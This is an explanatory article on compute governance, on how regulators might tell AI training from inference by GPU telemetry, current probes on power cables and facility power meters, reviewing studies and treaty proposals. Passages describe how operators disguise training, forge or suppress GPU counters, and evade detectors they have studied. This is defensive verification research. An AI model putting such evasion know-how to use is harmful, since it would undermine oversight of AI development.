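# Identifying AI training on non-GPU accelerators for compute governance

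## What training does to a machine, and why regulators want to detect it

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. That hardware consists of accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. An accelerator can train a neural network by adjusting the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine the network's behaviour, or it can run a network whose weights no longer change, which is called inference. Many proposed rules restrict training and permit inference, and these rules are of little use unless someone can tell the two apart from outside.

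Suppose an inspector visits a hall of several thousand accelerators. The operator has declared that they serve a finished language model to paying customers. The inspector may not read the code, the weights or the customers' prompts, because these are trade secrets or private. The inspector must judge whether anyone is training a model there using only indirect evidence: the power the racks draw, the traffic on the cables between them, and perhaps the chips' own readings of temperature and memory use. Deciding what kind of job a machine is running from signals that do not reveal the job's content is called workload classification. How well it can work depends on how training and inference physically affect the machine.

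### The training step

Training repeats one cycle, called the training step, many times. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the machine runs a batch of examples through the network layer by layer and compares the output with the right answer. Almost all of this is matrix multiplication, in which each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the batch. Because the batch holds many tokens, the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it thousands of times, so the speed of the pass depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic.

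The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates the gradient, which records, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed a little. Each layer needs two multiplications, each the size of the one in the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed for the calculation in the layer below. The backward pass therefore takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and arithmetic again limits its speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, since more arithmetic means more transistor switching and more energy. The extra work does take more time and energy per token, but a chip that runs forward passes without pause may well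 draw as many watts as one that runs backward passes. An inspector who doesn't know how many tokens the machine processed therefore can't determine the ratio from a power meter.

When many chips train one model, each usually computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The chips must combine these gradients before the step can finish, an operation known as all-reduce. The links between the chips limit its speed, and it leaves the multipliers largely idle. Engineers try to run as much of this exchange as they can during the backward pass, but any part that doesn't overlap leaves a gap in the computation.

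The last part of a training step is the optimizer update, which changes the weights. For each weight, the chip reads the old value, the gradient and usually a couple of running averages of earlier gradients, does a handful of operations, and writes the new values back. This is so little arithmetic for each byte moved that the update's speed is limited by memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory). The update is brief, but ordinary inference has no counterpart to it, so *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists changes to the weights in memory as a sign of training. It rates this sign as difficult to disguise but impossible to observe with present tools.

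An outsider can observe a GPU cluster alternating between computing and waiting. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes accelerators that run near their rated maximum power while they compute and draw much less while they wait for chips to exchange data. Compute-heavy phases typically fill 55 to 80% of each cycle, according to the GPU profiling studies that *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) relies on, so a four-second step would include 0.8 to 1.8 seconds of low power. Because all the chips wait for the slowest one at every step, the dips coincide across the machine. Large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), and they do so every few seconds.

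This regular rise and fall is the step cadence, which can help an inspector identify training but is not conclusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model of the cycle in which the basic frequency is fixed within a run but varies between runs with the size of the AI model, the batch, the division of work among chips, the links between them and the hardware. Small timing errors add up from step to step and spread the frequency around the same centre. Because no single frequency identifies training, the inspector has to look for regularity itself. A flat power trace does not rule out training either, because the swings can be removed. Swings of this size can endanger the electricity grid, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that the cluster's engineers removed them with software, for reasons unrelated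 to inspection.

### Inference

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the machine processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight for many tokens and its speed is limited by arithmetic. The calculation is the same as the forward pass of training, so a machine that did only prefill would be hard to tell from one that did only forward passes.

During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, the machine must move 140 billion bytes out of memory to produce one token for one user, and it performs about 140 billion operations with them, or about one per byte. A modern datacentre GPU could do a few hundred operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so its multipliers are idle for most of decode, and memory bandwidth limits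 the speed. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together. With fifty users in a batch, the machine does fifty times as many operations with each weight it fetches. A busy, well-run service therefore comes closer to being limited by arithmetic, and looks rather more like training than a quiet one does.

Training and inference also differ in timing, because users send inference requests when they please. Heim and colleagues expect the use of an accelerator's cores to stay roughly constant in training and to vary in inference. This is compatible with the pulsing just described because the two patterns appear on different timescales. A training run pulses within a few seconds but holds steady over hours, while demand for a chatbot follows the working day. Neither contrast is enough on its own to identify training, since a company that uses a model to work through ten million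 stored documents will also keep its chips steadily busy. Some jobs also combine training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then trains on the graded results, so one run contains long stretches of inference.

### GPUs, TPUs and wafers

The power measurements above concern GPUs. A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, with fast memory beside the processor. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs wired together. A TPU-type chip, named after Google's tensor processing unit, is built around a large grid of multipliers that pass intermediate results directly to one another rather than through memory. Cerebras's wafer-scale engine is a single processor that occupies most of a silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. Its memory is split into small portions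 next to its cores.

Training requires all of these machines to carry out the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update. How long each phase lasts, and which resource limits it, depends on the design. On a wafer-scale engine, much of the traffic that crosses cables in a GPU cluster can stay on one piece of silicon, and weights stored next to the cores travel a shorter distance. The pause for communication should therefore be shorter, and decode should spend less time waiting for weights. These expectations are inferred from the design and would need to be checked by measuring the current in the supply cable.

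### Rules that depend on the difference

The simplest rule of this kind is a reporting requirement. A United States executive order, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Such a threshold applies only to training runs, but a cluster that serves a popular model can also perform a very large number of operations. Heim and colleagues note that a customer's total compute gives an upper bound for any single job. Determining whether the customer ran a training job above the threshold can therefore also require classifying the workloads that make up that total.

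Detailed schemes for monitoring compute go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model DeepMind presented in 2022. In Shavit's scheme, a prover must show that its training runs obey the rules, and a verifier checks. The verifier may be a government overseeing companies or a state overseeing another state, and the rules may require developers to report large runs or ban such runs altogether. The scheme is not confined to GPUs, since the paper's definition of "ML chips" includes TPUs. Shavit saw no straightforward way to distinguish a training job from an unrelated job that the rules exempt. His scheme therefore has firmware on the chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, and the developer keeps enough records to prove to an inspector how those weights were produced.

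Heim and colleagues later proposed that cloud providers do the classification. In six interviews, providers said they often already collect the relevant data to optimise their services. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were much less hopeful about agreements between states, and called classification from power consumption and similar measures "likely difficult". They thought it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then collect correctly labelled examples from the machines they monitor. They also saw promise in a measure that exploits the need to exchange gradients during training. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but a link to the outside that could carry text answers and not gradients. This limit would make large distributed training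 inefficient even if no one could recognise it.

By 2025 the proposals had become fairly detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A verifier uses the sensor readings to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then checks that the declared jobs add up to the same amount. The report covers large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips for several months. According to the report, many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack.

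The most restrictive of these plans depends most on distinguishing training from inference. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while letting people continue to use existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs would have to be in a monitored facility. They estimate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside such a facility, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Within monitored facilities, monitors would first need to determine whether each chip is being used for training or inference.

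That plan's proponents concede that permitting inference makes sense only while existing models are safe to run. Once somebody has trained a dangerous one, the rules must cover inference too, with more invasive controls. Better algorithms also make verification harder. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, then the clusters that need monitoring shrink at the same rate, and the verifier must classify more and smaller machines. This is one reason Scher and colleagues propose restricting research.

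### Whom the verifier has to trust

The difficulty of the inspector's job depends more on who controls the chip than on the chip itself. It is easiest when a cloud provider has an honest customer. The provider owns the hardware and takes the readings, then uses them to check the customer's description of the job. Mistakes in this case come from the ordinary variety of jobs. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a blameless customer to a regulator.

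Detection is harder when a customer misstates the job, but the provider keeps an important advantage. Rahman and Tajdari describe this customer as controlling the software that runs on the rented machines but not the host operating system or the hardware. The provider can therefore still trust its readings, and the customer can alter only the behaviour they record. Doing so generally makes the job less efficient. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for a training run worth tens of millions of dollars, the loss could perhaps be large enough to make many disguises too expensive, though a customer with a strong enough motive will pay.

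Detection is hard when the operator controls the whole machine, including the software that the readings pass through, and this is the case that an inspector in the hall faces. Rahman and Tajdari can extend their method to such an operator only by assuming that a protected hardware mechanism stops anyone from switching off the chip's counters, altering their values or feeding false ones to the monitor. A verifier who does not want to rely on that assumption can use its own off-chip sensors, but these give a coarser view and require physical access. Baker and colleagues, whose concern is evasion by determined states, expect that an operator could circumvent both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research has made substantial progress.

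Many AI developers also run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues observe that an in-house provider has every incentive to collude with the developer, so regulators may have to rely on whistleblower schemes or direct inspection instead of an independent cloud provider. This problem is especially relevant to accelerators other than GPUs. Google designs its TPUs, operates the data centres that house them and trains its own models on them, so a regulator has no outside party there to ask for readings.

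## Identifying training from a GPU's own counters

When an independent cloud provider acts as an intermediary between a developer and a regulator, workload classification can begin with the provider's billing records, which list the machines each customer rented and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. The provider can use them to check whether a customer rented enough computing power to train one of the most capable models of the day. Tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for three months would have been enough, but eight for a weekend would not. Few of any one provider's customers rent at the larger scale, so this check rules out most jobs.

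Providers cannot tell from billing records what a customer did with the machines, but they also log power consumption and the traffic between machines, because they need both to keep the service running. Some also log how heavily each accelerator uses its cores and memory. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier-scale training run to appear in such data as a very large number of accelerators used at a fairly constant rate. The accelerators would exchange data in the regular patterns that result from dividing a model or a batch among chips, and little traffic would pass between the cluster and the internet. The low outside traffic would distinguish the run from a chatbot service, where every request and answer crosses the provider's outer network, but not from a job that processes stored documents, which can also run for days with little outside traffic.

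Early attempts to automate this judgement were encouraging. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier by Weiss and colleagues that distinguished ten AI model architectures with 95% accuracy, using recordings of jobs on MIT's Supercloud system. This is a different task from distinguishing training from inference, and Heim's group doubted that such accuracy would hold in a commercial datacentre. The researchers in these studies had mostly run the jobs themselves so that they knew what each recording contained, which probably made the software and data more uniform than those of real customers. The studies also covered few kinds and sizes of machine.

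### Nine readings, once a second

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a GPU's telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, can reveal training. They used only data from NVIDIA's management library (NVML), which administrators use to monitor their GPUs. They collected nine values: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the rates at which data enters and leaves over the link to the host computer. They read all nine once a second, which does not measurably slow the job. None of the values contains code, weights or training data.

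The experimenters recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from the laptop RTX 4050 to the datacentre B200, with at most eight GPUs in one machine. Training accounted for 867 of the runs. Of these, 446 were ordinary, ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and the experimenters disguised the other 421. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 had nothing to do with AI and included scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines.

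The main result uses recordings cut into overlapping 30-second windows, each summarised in 166 numbers called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics such as the mean, range and percentiles, with thirteen for each of the nine readings. The others describe how the readings change over time and relate to one another.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the window's features, such as whether mean power exceeds some number of watts. The trees are built from different random samples of the labelled examples, so they make different errors, and the average of their outputs serves as the probability that the window shows training. No run supplied windows for both building and testing the forest, since the forest could otherwise have scored well by matching a window to its neighbours from the same run.

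The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows from inference and other permitted work as training. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. Logistic regression, which adds up the features using a fixed weight for each, reached only 89.8% on the same data, which means much of the information is in combinations of features.

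The paper presents 98.2% as the accuracy on undisguised work, but that figure comes from 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so many disguised runs must be among them. When Rahman and Tajdari tested kinds of undisguised jobs that they had left out of the examples, accuracy averaged 97.6%. The method also worked well on GPU models left out in the same way.

The 1,404 recorded runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average, so the windows come from jobs that had barely started. A large training run lasts for weeks or months. The collection also lacks inference services with many simultaneous users, which is the workload that the operator of a large data hall is most likely to declare. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this gap, along with the lack of multi-machine clusters and of chips from any maker but NVIDIA.

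### What the features respond to

Mean power, the simplest feature, helps separate training from decode, during which the multipliers are often idle. Patel and colleagues found in 2023 that training drew more power than inference in Microsoft's cloud datacentres. Prefill and large-batch inference are harder to separate from training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and compared their arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved to or from memory) with that of training. In 101 of them, or 35%, intensity fell within the training range, and some prefill jobs matched training almost exactly. This overlap shows that no threshold on intensity can separate training from inference, although 35% is not an estimate for ordinary work because they chose the configurations as difficult cases.

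They therefore added features that describe change over time. A Fourier transform breaks the power readings down into regular rhythms and measures how strongly power repeats itself. Autocorrelation does something similar by comparing each reading with those 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. The obvious physical cause of such repetition is the cycle of training steps, but one reading a second cannot capture a rhythm faster than one cycle every two seconds. A small model on a single GPU may finish several steps within a second, and these blur together or appear as a false, slower rhythm. Longer steps remain visible, as do slower cycles such as the pause that many training programs make after each epoch (a full pass through the data). The paper calls this feature "epoch periodicity".

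The memory features reflect what a training step has to store. Inference needs memory for the weights and working space for the requests in progress. Training also needs room for gradients and the optimizer's running averages, and it has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. A training program typically allocates this memory during its first few steps and needs about the same amount at every later one, so memory use climbs quickly and then levels off. Rahman and Tajdari measure how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off. An inference program's memory use also levels off after the weights load, but unless the program reserves memory in advance, its use may keep changing as conversations grow longer. These features help only if monitoring begins before the job does, because an inspector who connects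 in the middle of a run has missed the climb.

Another feature is the correlation between power and memory readings. Rahman and Tajdari list it among the signals hardest to suppress while training continues. This is probably because each training step drives arithmetic and memory traffic on the same schedule, whereas in an inference service their balance shifts as requests move from prefill to decode.

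Cumulative energy, the power reading summed over time, can help identify training because the backward pass requires extra arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to use about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and they think energy-based features may become more important as people hiding training learn to defeat the other features. However, the monitor does not have the token count. Over a fixed window, cumulative energy is mean power multiplied by the window's length, so it can add information beyond mean power only when summed over a longer period.

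For practical use, the paper proposes two forests in sequence. The first uses all the features to classify whether a job is AI. The second classifies whether an AI job is training, using the shape and rhythm of the readings rather than the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Absolute levels differ between GPU models, and a forest that depended on them might do little more than recognise the particular chips and AI models in its examples.

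### How many alarms are false

With a false-alarm rate of 3%, most alarms would be false in a datacentre where training is rare. Suppose that a provider's customers run 10,000 permitted jobs and ten training jobs, and that the rates for windows also hold for whole jobs. The detector would flag about 300 permitted jobs, so even if it also flags all ten training jobs, only about one in 31 flagged jobs would be training. In the experiment, more than 97% of the flagged windows were training, but the published rates imply that training made up more than half of the windows tested. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the provider's alarms to be correct.

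The rates for whole jobs could be better or worse than this. A day-long job fills 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and at 3% about 86 of them would raise an alarm, so a rule that flagged a job after one suspicious window would flag nearly every job of that length. If the errors were random, a provider could avoid this by flagging only jobs in which most windows look like training. But the errors probably aren't random. An unusual but permitted job is likely to resemble training the whole time it runs, and averaging across its windows would not clear it. Rahman and Tajdari do not report a rate for whole jobs, which a regulator would need.

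A provider can also reduce false alarms by raising the probability threshold for flagging training, but the detector will then miss more training. A regulator searching for covert training may prefer to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

A better solution is to use billing records to select the large jobs first. If only 50 of the 10,000 permitted jobs use enough hardware to matter, the same detector produces one or two false alarms among them, which a person can investigate. Heim and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which the provider selects the large customers, asks them to declare what they are running, checks the declarations automatically and investigates further where the classifier is unsure. This works well for a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but less well for the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed, because it covers every cluster with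 more computing power than 16 H100s and many more jobs would pass the filter.

### More detailed counters

More detailed readings might reduce the errors. NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, can count the operations performed and the bytes loaded by each kernel, a small program that the GPU runs for one task such as a matrix multiplication. Xu and colleagues (2026) used such counts in Wave, a system that checks a model's size during inference without access to its weights. The public code (sept-usc's *Wave*) includes tests on three NVIDIA GPUs. The method works because the number of operations in each multiplication depends on the dimensions of the model's layers. To check a claim that a model has at least a certain size, the software searches for a smaller model that could have produced the same counts, and rejects the claim if it finds one. A customer paying for a large model could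 use this method to check that the provider is not running a smaller one.

Wave does not try to detect training. In principle, counts for each kernel could reveal the optimizer update itself, which readings of total power once a second cannot isolate. But Rahman and Tajdari estimate that collecting these counts adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. No operator would tolerate this continuously, though a verifier might use it for spot checks. Wave's own minimum-size tests profile the generation of only two tokens.

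Part of the slowdown comes from using a debugging tool for a purpose its makers did not intend. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes circuits inside the GPU that check its activity as it runs and increase running time by an average of 4.6%. They are designed to detect tampering with GPU programs, and a chip maker would have to build them in, but this small increase suggests that detailed monitoring need not be slow.

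### Readings that the operator cannot forge

All of these methods assume that the counter readings are genuine, but an inspector cannot rely on that when the operator controls the whole machine. Even with genuine readings, detection of deliberately disguised training fell to 43–87% in the hardest cases, where the party hiding it had studied the detector and used a disguise missing from the detector's examples. Rahman and Tajdari compare such knowledge of the detector to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. The forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* (2026) argues that it would be normal between rival states, since each would insist on inspecting the detector before accepting it.

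Rahman and Tajdari list what the hardware would have to provide before a regulator could rely on their result. The monitor needs a protected read path, meaning a route from the chip's sensors that the operator's software cannot alter, perhaps through a sealed part of the GPU's firmware. The chip has to sign the readings with a key held in hardware so that the verifier can detect changes made on the way. Each transmission needs a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old recording as new. The machine also has to prove that it is running the approved monitoring software, including the forest, because an altered copy could label every job as inference.

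According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and anyone with administrator rights on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Processor makers sell protected enclaves, areas of a chip that the rest of the machine's software cannot read or change, but researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's. NVIDIA does not claim that its version, called confidential computing, withstands advanced physical attacks. This matters because an operator has the chips in its own building and can take them apart.

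Readings that haven't been falsified may also be inexact. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's documentation specifies 5% accuracy only for the power readings of two old GPU generations, Fermi and Kepler, and gives no figure for the energy counter of the chip in the A100. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power readings of a desktop RTX 5080 against a smart plug at the wall. During undisguised work, the plug's reading rose by an average of 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported, although individual readings were typically about 38 watts off the fitted line. The GPU's readings were accurate enough, at least on that machine, to track a job's power over time.

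Monfared and colleagues explore a method that does not need the counters. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number and uses its own clock to measure how long the answer takes. A GPU busy with other work takes longer. One puzzle requires a search by trial and error. On an NVIDIA T4, a language model occupying about 2 GB of memory delayed the answers to this puzzle moderately, and one occupying about 9 GB delayed them more. Solving times for this puzzle vary widely by chance, so the verifier needs many answers, and solving puzzles constantly consumes power.

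Another test uses the GPU's memory and has much less overhead. The verifier fills part of the memory with incompressible random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that needs scattered pieces of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, the GPU has to fetch the pieces over a slower link, and the answer arrives late.

Rahman and Tajdari cite this work under a title about detecting training, but it measures whether a GPU is busy and whether its memory is occupied. The language models that competed with the puzzles were running inference, and a training job would cause the same kind of delay. The method would suit checking a rule that certain chips must stay idle, but an inspector cannot use it to determine whether a busy chip is training. The puzzles also rely on a GPU's matrix units and memory, so a verifier would have to design new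 ones for a different accelerator.

Rahman has since turned to sensors that do not depend on the chip's own reports. The reason, according to *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, is that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries, or in any operating system running beside the job, could let someone insert false readings that make training look like inference.

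## Identifying training from power and network traffic measured outside the chip

A verifier can avoid forged readings by using its own equipment to measure the machine. The operator can change what a current probe on the supply cable records only by changing the current, which usually means changing the job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, propose such a probe as an extra layer of defence alongside telemetry, though they accept that it would probably need continuous monitoring on site.

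The operator also has to accept the sensor, a foreign device in a building that holds trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design, and that the operator scan the devices on arrival and take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as in nuclear inspections. The verifier would use suppliers it trusts, put the devices in cases that show tampering, and check the building for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

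Off-chip sensors can work with chips already in use, whereas security features inside a chip have to be designed in. How much the sensors can reveal depends on their distance from the chip. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but they would also record the power used by fans, ordinary processors and network equipment. Measuring each accelerator precisely might require new parts inside every server, between the chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so a sensor for every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices.

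### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp measured changes in the current through the cables that power a single NVIDIA H200 board. They used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable. Only a changing current induces a voltage in the loop, so the probe records only fluctuations, in this case those between 34 Hz and 30 MHz. Each recording lasted five seconds, at about ten million readings a second.

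Of the 930 recordings of undisguised work, 680 covered 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model was recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. These were full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights of an existing model; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small set of added weights; and training with gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches before each optimizer update. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms, isolated matrix multiplications and an idle GPU.

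This detector, like the one Rahman and Tajdari proposed for practical use, consists of two random forests in sequence. It uses 30 features, of which 22 describe how the signal's fluctuations divide among frequencies and eight describe how their strength rises and falls over time. None depends on the absolute size of the signal. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the detector on language models that were not in its training data, and it classified 97% of recordings correctly. Labelling every recording as training would have scored 55%, because 510 of the 930 were recordings of training.

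They also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. F1 combines the share of recordings given a label that belong to that class with the share of the class's recordings that the detector finds. The macro average counts training, inference and non-AI work equally, so the score would be much lower if the detector had done badly on inference, the smallest class with 170 recordings.

The optimizer update stands out most in the recordings. The current fluctuates strongly and fairly evenly during the forward and backward passes. The fluctuation then dips briefly and deeply while the chip updates the weights, before the next forward pass begins. The probe cannot register the steady part of the current, so the recordings show only changes in the fluctuation. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the update to be quieter because memory bandwidth limits its speed, but they measured only the dip, not its cause.

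They measure the depth of the dip by averaging the strength of the fluctuations over 20 milliseconds, dividing the lowest such average in the recording by the recording's median, and subtracting the result from one. The depth is near zero for steady work and near one if the fluctuations almost vanish. In the training recordings that were hardest to detect, the median depth was still about 0.68. An idle moment also produces a dip, so they also check its frequencies. During an update, most of the remaining signal lies below 10 kHz, while an idle chip leaves mainly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz.

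A rule based on this dip can correct the forest when it mistakes training for inference. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it relabelled none of their inference or non-AI recordings, so the lack of extra false alarms on those recordings is weak evidence that the rule avoids them. It did add some false alarms on held-out recordings. Four attempts to disguise training reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. A detector not trained on the disguise being tested caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding the dip rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98%.

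The detector needed far fewer than the ten million readings a second that the experiment recorded. It was still 94.6% accurate with one reading in every 256, or about 38,000 a second. Nearly all the signal lies below 20 kHz, and the phases of a training step differ most clearly below 200 Hz. A verifier could therefore use cheaper recording equipment, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not test rates below 38,000 readings a second.

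The inference jobs were all prefill-style forward passes with the same batch size as the training jobs, and none included decode. This strengthens the result by removing easy differences, such as the low power of decode, so that only the backward pass and the update distinguish training from inference. But it also weakens the result, because a real service consists largely of decode for many users at once, and the recordings don't show how often such a service would look like training. The non-AI jobs were also single operations in a loop, which are simpler than a weather model or a rendering job.

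Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but for three models Gargiulo and Kulp shortened the accumulation cycle to ensure this. Steps in a large run can take longer than five seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update. Scher and Thiergart put the time per batch at 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024. Longer recordings would solve this problem. It is less clear how the dip would change across thousands of chips, because a test on one H200 cannot show the effect of dividing the optimizer's work, which should shorten each chip's update, or of pausing for communication in every step.

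### The step cadence at the facility's meter

If the verifier can meter only a row of racks or a whole building, it may get about ten readings a second. The optimizer update is too brief to show up at that rate, so the verifier has to rely on the rhythm of training steps, which repeat about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* develops a detector for this rhythm.

All of its detection rates come from simulated power traces, because the researchers had no recordings from a facility with many GPUs. The training simulation follows the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, whose numbers come from published measurements. That model could be compared with real facilities only in a general way, since the detailed data are proprietary. The inference simulation has weaker support, because the researchers built it themselves from the way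 serving software schedules requests and have not checked it against measured traces. They tried to make detection difficult by giving inference more power than training in the frequency range the detector searches.

The size of the power swings depends on whether chips have to wait for one another. The researchers found that a single A100 training at full load drew about 370 watts, which varied by only a few watts, or 0.4% of board power, with each training step. A lone card never pauses to exchange gradients with other chips. In a cluster, the published measurements behind the simulation show power dropping by about 30% during synchronisation, and *EasyRider* reports much larger drops. The rhythm at a facility's meter therefore comes mainly from synchronisation among many chips and hardly at all from the arithmetic of training. A machine that needs less synchronisation should produce a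 weaker rhythm.

The deep dip that Gargiulo and Kulp found on one GPU is compatible with the 0.4%. Their probe tracks fluctuations over a few milliseconds. If an update takes 30 milliseconds of a one-second step, cutting power by two thirds during the update would lower the step's average power by only 2%.

A steady rhythm in a power trace appears in its frequency spectrum as a narrow line. In a real cluster this line drifts, which makes it harder to find, because an overheating GPU or a congested link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A conventional test, which looks for a peak at one frequency, detected 98% of simulated training traces when the line did not drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz, and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

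The researchers therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone whose pitch wanders. It takes five minutes of power readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced a sixteenth of a hertz apart. It then looks for a path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about. The score of the best path is

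V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(j, kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the position of the path in frame j, counted in steps of a sixteenth of a hertz. L is the natural logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median power in the same frame. The first sum rewards a path for staying on frequencies that stand out. The second charges one unit for each step the path moves, so a move pays only if it gains more than one unit of L, equivalent to a signal 2.7 times as strong in one frame.

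The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of the 23³⁶ possible paths without trying them all. It goes through the frames in order and keeps, for each frequency, only the best path that ends there. A training run gets a high score because one path can follow its line for five minutes. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but these change from frame to frame, and each jump lowers the score of a path that follows them. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

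At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker caught every simulated training trace with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. The slowdowns that operators report would shift a 1 Hz cadence by only a few tenths of a hertz, so the larger drifts test the tracker under harsher conditions than operators report. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up a tenth of the simulated facility's AI load whether or not a large run was present, so the tracker also had to distinguish a large run from other training.

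At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a facility doing only permitted work would set off about three false alarms a day. To judge whole days, the researchers combine the windows into a running total that starts at one. Each window multiplies the total by a number that depends on how its score ranks against 5,000 windows of permitted work. A window raises the total only if it scores higher than about three quarters of those 5,000, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. The highest-scoring windows multiply the total by about 35, so two in a row can set off the alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, there were three false alarms.

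This calculation assumes that errors in different windows are independent. That is as doubtful here as it was for telemetry, because a permitted job with a regular rhythm would raise the total all day. The ranking also depends on having the right permitted work for comparison. Here that work came from the simulation, but a real verifier would need recordings from the facility.

A fairly ordinary meter will work if it takes at least two readings a second and averages the power over at most half a second for each reading. Averaging over a full second combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, which hides the rhythm. In the simulations, this cut detection to 32%, even with 20 readings a second. Detection was 33% with one reading a second, so the telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari used would be too slow for this method.

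Two readings a second are enough only because the tracker can find the false, slower rhythms that cadences above 1 Hz leave in the data. Many meters have a filter that removes them, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search. Billing meters can't be used here because they typically add up energy over many minutes.

The most successful disguise in the simulations escaped detection in 13% of runs after a day, but it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result in a small training experiment. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart guessed that slowing training by about 20% might make it look like inference. Researchers have since measured higher overheads, but only for the disguises they tried.

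### Other causes of a regular load

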